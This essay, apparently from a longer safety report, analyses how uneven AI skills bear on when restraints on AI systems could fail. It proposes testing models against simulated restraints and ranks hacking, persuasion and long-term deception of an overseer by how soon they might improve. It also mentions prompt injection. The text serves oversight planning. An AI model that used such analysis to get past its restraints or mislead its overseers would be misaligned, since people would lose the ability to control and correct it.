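An experiment could separate the three rules for combining skills. Researchers would measure several dozen AI models on each relevant skill, then set them all against the same simulated restraint, with instructions to get past it so that differences in willingness matter less. They would summarise each model's $n$ skill scores $a_k$ with a formula that covers all three rules:

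$$M_p = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} a_k^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

When $p$ is 1, $M_p$ is the plain average, which suits skills that compensate for one another. As $p$ becomes very large, $M_p$ approaches the strongest skill, and as $p$ becomes very negative, it approaches the weakest. The researchers would look for the value of $p$ that best predicts which models get past the restraint. That value affects how the specialist and the all-rounder from the earlier example compare.

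| Value of $p$ | Specialist (90, 30, 30) | All-rounder (50, 50, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 30 | 50 |
| −1 | 39 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 69 | 50 |
| Very large | 90 | 50 |

If $p$ is below 1, the all-rounder is the greater threat, as in the claim that a jagged specialist is safer than a smooth agent. If $p$ is above 1, the specialist is the greater threat, so overseers should watch the AI's best skill.

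The experiment would need models with uneven scores, because three similar scores give nearly the same $M_p$ for any $p$. Most current models that are strong on one benchmark are strong on others, so researchers might have to create specialists by giving copies of one model extra training in a single skill. They would also have to repeat the experiment for each kind of restraint, because an AI might get through a network boundary by hacking alone but also need persuasion and good timing to get past a careful human approver.

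## Will the unevenness last?

An AI that hacks well but plans poorly is held back only until its planning improves. If its weak skills catch up with its strong ones within a few months, a developer loses little by preparing for a single date at which AI outgrows its restraints. If catching up takes ten years, some restraints could fail long before that date.

Toner argued in her October 2025 talk that the unevenness could last a long time. She thought AI might keep getting better and also "keep sucking in important ways". She did not claim that AI would be harmless or slow to change things, and she accepted that it could eventually surpass people at most or all tasks. But she thought forecasters paid too much attention to where the trend ends and too little to the order in which skills arrive and the time between them.

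### Toner's obstacles

Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best when a computer can recognise success, such as when a program passes its tests. Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* explains that when attempts need human graders, a model gets only as many as the developer can pay for, and harder tasks need more specialised graders. It is hard to define a reward for business strategy, or for planning a child's summer around camps, friends and reviews, even though planning a summer takes no great intellect.

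Another obstacle is context. A company's code is text, so a developer can give all of it to a model. One of Toner's colleagues, who manages research funding at Georgetown, has to use several awkward computer systems, work with some outdated guidance, know whom to ask for an exception, and stay on good terms with them. Toner doubted that anyone could paste all this into a model, and expected that a system built for Georgetown would need rebuilding elsewhere.

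AI also does worse where somebody wants it to fail. A scientist using AI for research has no opponent, but a company whose AI deals with the public has to expect hackers, and an army has to expect an enemy. Toner said that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI will read, already slows the use of AI agents.

Finally, many definitions of general AI now cover only cognitive tasks, roughly those a person could do remotely. Toner noted that this already assumes a large difference between mental and physical work, and that the boundary is blurred. Her husband, a chemist, builds parts for his experiments and once taped a takeaway container to his apparatus. A senior scientist could in principle advise him by video, but she doubted that an AI without decades of tinkering in laboratories could advise him well. She also thought that chatting with one person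 was very different from managing a group with conflicting aims over several years.

These obstacles differ in how much they help keep an AI restrained. Physical clumsiness offers little protection if an AI could get past its restraints using only a computer. Lack of context protects overseers only until the developer gives the AI the company's documents and messages to make it more useful. Weakness against opponents may even be a danger, because an outsider could exploit it to turn the AI against its overseers. Slow feedback is the most reassuring obstacle, because a months-long plan to mislead an overseer would be hard to practise.

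### What a model can practise

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, generalised the point about feedback in November 2025. He argued in *Verifiability* that AI automates whatever people can verify, whereas older software automated whatever they could specify. A model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. Other skills have to improve through weaker methods, such as imitating people, or as a side effect of other training.

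The table applies his conditions to several tasks.

| Task | Can the model start again? | Can it make many attempts? | Can a computer judge the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a maths problem with a known answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Find a hidden text in a prepared test system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change a stranger's opinion in a short chat | Yes, with a new person | Yes, at a cost | Yes, from a survey |
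| Run a business for several years | No | No | Only after years |
| Keep one overseer's trust for a year | Rarely | No | Not reliably |

On this account, hacking should improve early and long-term deception late, with persuasion in between. Developers could probably train persuasion more directly than Toner's emphasis on human relationships suggests. The UK persuasion experiments used this kind of automatic reward, in the form of a reward model, and it worked well on a small model.

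Skills also improve where developers add data. In Dubach's notes, *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy attributes a jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to extra chess data in the training. He contrasts such strengths with models that advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, although the car has to get there too. If he is right, overseers could learn more about the next strong skill from a developer's training plans than from a general score. This would fit Burnham's "contingent" world, in which developers have to improve skills one at a time.

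Karpathy's rule is easy to apply in hindsight, because once AI has mastered a task, people can usually find some way it was checkable. A more convincing test would be to rate how checkable tasks are first, then wait to see which ones AI gets better at.

### One weak part

In *The Shape of AI* (2025), Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers who introduced the jagged frontier, argued that small weaknesses also matter because a single one can prevent an AI from doing a whole job. He described a study in which GPT-4.1, with careful instructions and support, took two days to redo 12 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough surveys of medical research. The work would have taken people about 12 years, and the AI was more accurate. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to deal with them.

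Suppose a job has 11 steps that must all succeed, and an AI has a 99% chance of completing each of ten steps and a 20% chance of completing the other. It completes the job 18% of the time. If a developer raises the weak step to 95%, the AI completes the job 86% of the time, although ten of its 11 skills haven't changed. Perfecting the ten strong steps instead would raise the success rate only to 20%.

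Mollick therefore expects AI to advance in sudden jumps. He borrowed the term *reverse salient* from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for a single problem that holds back a whole system, such as an electricity network. For example, models could already summarise a book for a presentation, but they had to produce the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. When Google released a much better image generator, models could almost immediately turn the same summaries into good slides.

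Mollick's main example of a remaining weakness is memory. Language models do not permanently learn from new tasks as people do, and he thought this might be harder to fix than researchers expect. In that case, AI could be superhuman in many areas without ever being able to do everything people can.

An overseer who relies on such a weakness could lose the protection suddenly. Mollick thought the public would get little warning, because companies work on bottlenecks in private. The company itself would have more warning, since it chooses which weakness to work on. People can also arrange work to avoid an AI's weak step. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, expects them to design new sequences of tasks in which every step suits AI. An AI that cannot do something the human way may still reach the same result.

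### Weaknesses that closed

Mollick also described the opposing view, which the writer Tomas Pueyo illustrated in a widely shared picture. In this view, human ability stays roughly fixed while AI ability keeps growing, so AI will eventually surpass people even where it is relatively weak. It wouldn't matter that an AI was worse at running a vending machine than at maths if it was still better than any human at both.

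The record of ARC-AGI supports this view. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs these tests, looks for problems that are easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few examples with coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3 has small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them.

| Test | Early score | Later score |
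|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation's standard software | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, with the developer's own context management | | 99.9% (September 2026) |

ARC-AGI-2 went from almost complete failure to near mastery in 14 months. On ARC-AGI-3, the comparable scores rose by 62 points in six months.

GPT-6 Astra got both September scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same day. They differed because of the surrounding software, which for the higher score used OpenAI features that manage what the model keeps in view as it plays. This looks like one of Mollick's bottlenecks, and suggests that much of the remaining weakness lay in handling information over a long game. The 62.7% is the fairer measure of how far models have improved since March. The 99.9% matters more to an overseer, because an AI's abilities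 in use depend on the software its developer gives it.

Google DeepMind's jaggedness index also fell from one Gemini model to the next, but the calculation used only two tasks, one of them the original ARC-AGI. Coey reached the opposite conclusion in May. He argued, without giving measurements, that the best performance keeps rising while every model still makes basic mistakes somewhere, so the gap between best and worst is growing. *AI in 2025* (2025), an annual review's editorial that presents its judgements as subjective, similarly found models much more impressive than a year earlier but "not proportionally more useful". Its author thought they had gained most where developers had deliberately improved them.

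### Why new tests start near zero

High scores on ARC-AGI-2 show that models can now solve that kind of puzzle, but the weakness behind the early failures may remain, because a test covers only a sample of what a model might fail at and developers know what the sample looks like. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025), Karpathy pointed out that benchmarks are checkable almost by definition, so developers can create similar tasks and train on them. He wondered what it would look like to beat every benchmark without reaching general AI.

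A low score on a new test is weak evidence too, because designers choose tasks that current models fail. Suppose models fail 300 of 1,000 kinds of task in one year and 30 two years later, and each time a designer builds a benchmark from 20 of the failures. Both benchmarks start at 0%, although models have overcome 90% of the original weaknesses by the time the second is built. If models learn only the tasks in the first benchmark, its score rises to 100% while 280 weaknesses remain.

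The number of tasks a designer had to try to find the failures would be more informative. A designer would need to try about 67 random tasks to find 20 failures in the first year and about 670 in the later one. Designers don't usually publish how many tasks they rejected after finding that models could do them.

Benchmarks seem to be losing their usefulness sooner. Chen notes in *State of Benchmarks* that the first ARC-AGI lasted five years, but GPT-5.2-Pro reached 54% on its successor within a year. Terminal Bench, which tests work through a computer's command line, needed a second version after about six months. Shorter benchmark lives would be expected if weaknesses were closing faster, but they could also mean that developers now train for each famous benchmark sooner.

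Measuring AI on real work can produce the same illusion. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra discussed counting what share of open software problems AI solves on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Once AI can solve one type of problem, people will use it for all problems of that type, so the ones left open will be those it can't solve. The share could stay low for years while AI improved enormously.

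### Can AI research remove the rest?

The most important argument against lasting unevenness is that once AI can do AI research, it could work on whatever AI is still bad at. Toner called this a standard reason to expect jaggedness to go away and said the people who believe it might be right. But in an interview, ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, she also said that if jaggedness persists, an automated researcher that makes ten years of progress in six months is less likely.

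The two arguments disagree about whether AI will be good at all of the research or only parts of it. So far, models do much better at technical tasks with checkable results than at choosing what to research. Coey warns against assuming that scientific judgement will stay human, since AI has already matched people at recognising faces and producing language, abilities that evolution also favoured. He can imagine an AI that repeats Einstein's discoveries of 1905 but still loses to the best human at selling business software.

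Even an excellent automated researcher needs to know whether a change has improved the skill it is working on. If it takes two years to find out whether a long-term plan worked, faster research doesn't shorten the wait. Narayanan similarly argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can advance, because systems have to learn some things from real use, where mistakes can have serious consequences. Mollick gives clinical trials as an example of a delay that intelligence doesn't remove, since recruiting and treating patients takes time.

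An AI could avoid this limit if what it learned on checkable tasks carried over to the others. Cotra worried that companies might use only simulations and their own internal work to build a system that learns any new task from a few examples, and that the world would be unprepared for its abilities. Narayanan accepted that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would be strong evidence against his speed limit.

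### From the first skill to the last

The time between an AI's first and last skills passing people depends on how fast the last one improves. Suppose an AI's best skill has just reached human level and gains 20 points a year on a scale with no maximum, while its weakest skill is 40 points below human level.

| What happens to the weakest skill | Years until it passes people | Lead of the best skill by then |
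|---|---|---|
| Gains 40 points a year | 1 | 20 points |
| Gains 5 points a year | 8 | 160 points |
| Gains 5 a year until AI research speeds up all progress tenfold after year 3 | 3.5 | 160 points |
| As above, but half the time it needs is waiting that nobody can shorten | 5.75 | 610 points |

In the third case, the weak skill gains 15 points in three years and the remaining 25 in six months. Automated research cuts the interval from eight years to three and a half, but the AI is just as uneven at the end because the best skill also speeds up. In the fourth case, the weak skill speeds up only 1.8 times, to about 9 points a year, while the best skill gains 200 points a year.

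Someone who expects restraints to fail only once AI has surpassed people at every skill could be late by as much as the whole interval between the first skill and the last. One year may be tolerable if a developer can replace a restraint in a few months, but eight years is not. The third case is harder to plan for because a single threshold would be badly wrong for the first three years and then nearly right, as AI surpasses people at all the remaining skills within six months.

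In all four cases, the AI's best skill is already better than people's by the time its worst skill matches theirs. Coey therefore calls worst-case performance a lagging indicator and thinks relying on it is close to the opposite of caution.

The interval also grows with the number of skills on the list. If $n$ skills pass people at random, independent dates within a ten-year period, the average time between the first and the last is

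$$10 \times \frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

This gives 3.3 years for two skills, 6.7 for five and 9 for twenty. Each new test that models fail can push the last date back, even if it tests a skill unrelated to restraints. An overseer should count only the skills needed for some route past a particular restraint.

Machines passed the best humans at chess in 1997, so the interval has lasted nearly 30 years for AI as a whole. It is shorter for general-purpose models. As Toner noted, leading models of 2024 such as GPT-4o got about half of GPQA's graduate-level science questions right, well below the experts' scores. The best models have since passed the experts on that test, and a forecast made shortly before Astra's release was that models would match experts at abstract reasoning in 2027. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy estimates that the rest will take about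 a decade, though he considers the remaining problems tractable.

### Measurements that would decide it

Transfer is the most important thing to measure. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observed in *Breaking Barriers* that earlier work tested reinforcement-trained models on the same kinds of task they had practised, which can't show whether the gains spread. Researchers could divide the points a model gains on unpractised skills by the points it gains on practised ones, and repeat this for each new generation. A ratio of a quarter matches the eight-year case above, in which one skill gains 20 points a year and the other gains 5. A ratio that climbed towards 1 over two or three generations would be good evidence that the weak skills are starting to improve along with the strong ones. Only a developer can run this test properly, because outsiders don't know what a model practised.

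Researchers could also choose a fixed set of tasks at random from the work people do, before anyone knows which ones AI will fail. They would keep the tasks secret, compare each model with the same group of professionals, and record when AI first outperforms them on each task. If unevenness is fading, the gaps between these dates should shrink over time. Tasks without a checkable answer would need human judges, which would make the study expensive, but leaving out those tasks would exclude the skills in dispute.

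Such a study could also test Karpathy's rule. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) rated the tasks in every US occupation by how well AI could learn them through reinforcement learning. If AI improves much faster on the tasks rated easiest than on the rest over the next two years, a lack of good feedback is probably holding it back on the others. If it improves just as fast on the hardest tasks, Toner's first obstacle matters less than she thought.

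Reliability needs to be measured separately, because an AI that succeeds half the time at a weak skill may still be useless for a plan that allows only one attempt. Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think of an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He said this would be "super convincing", but he had seen no sign that more computing power alone would produce such an agent.

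Developers could settle part of the question about automated research by publishing how fast AI is improving at each skill. Anthropic's estimates that its progress has roughly doubled in speed combine many skills. If progress in judgement and long-term planning has sped up as much as progress in coding, the interval is shrinking, as in the third row of the table, but if nearly all the acceleration is in coding, faster research is making AI more uneven.
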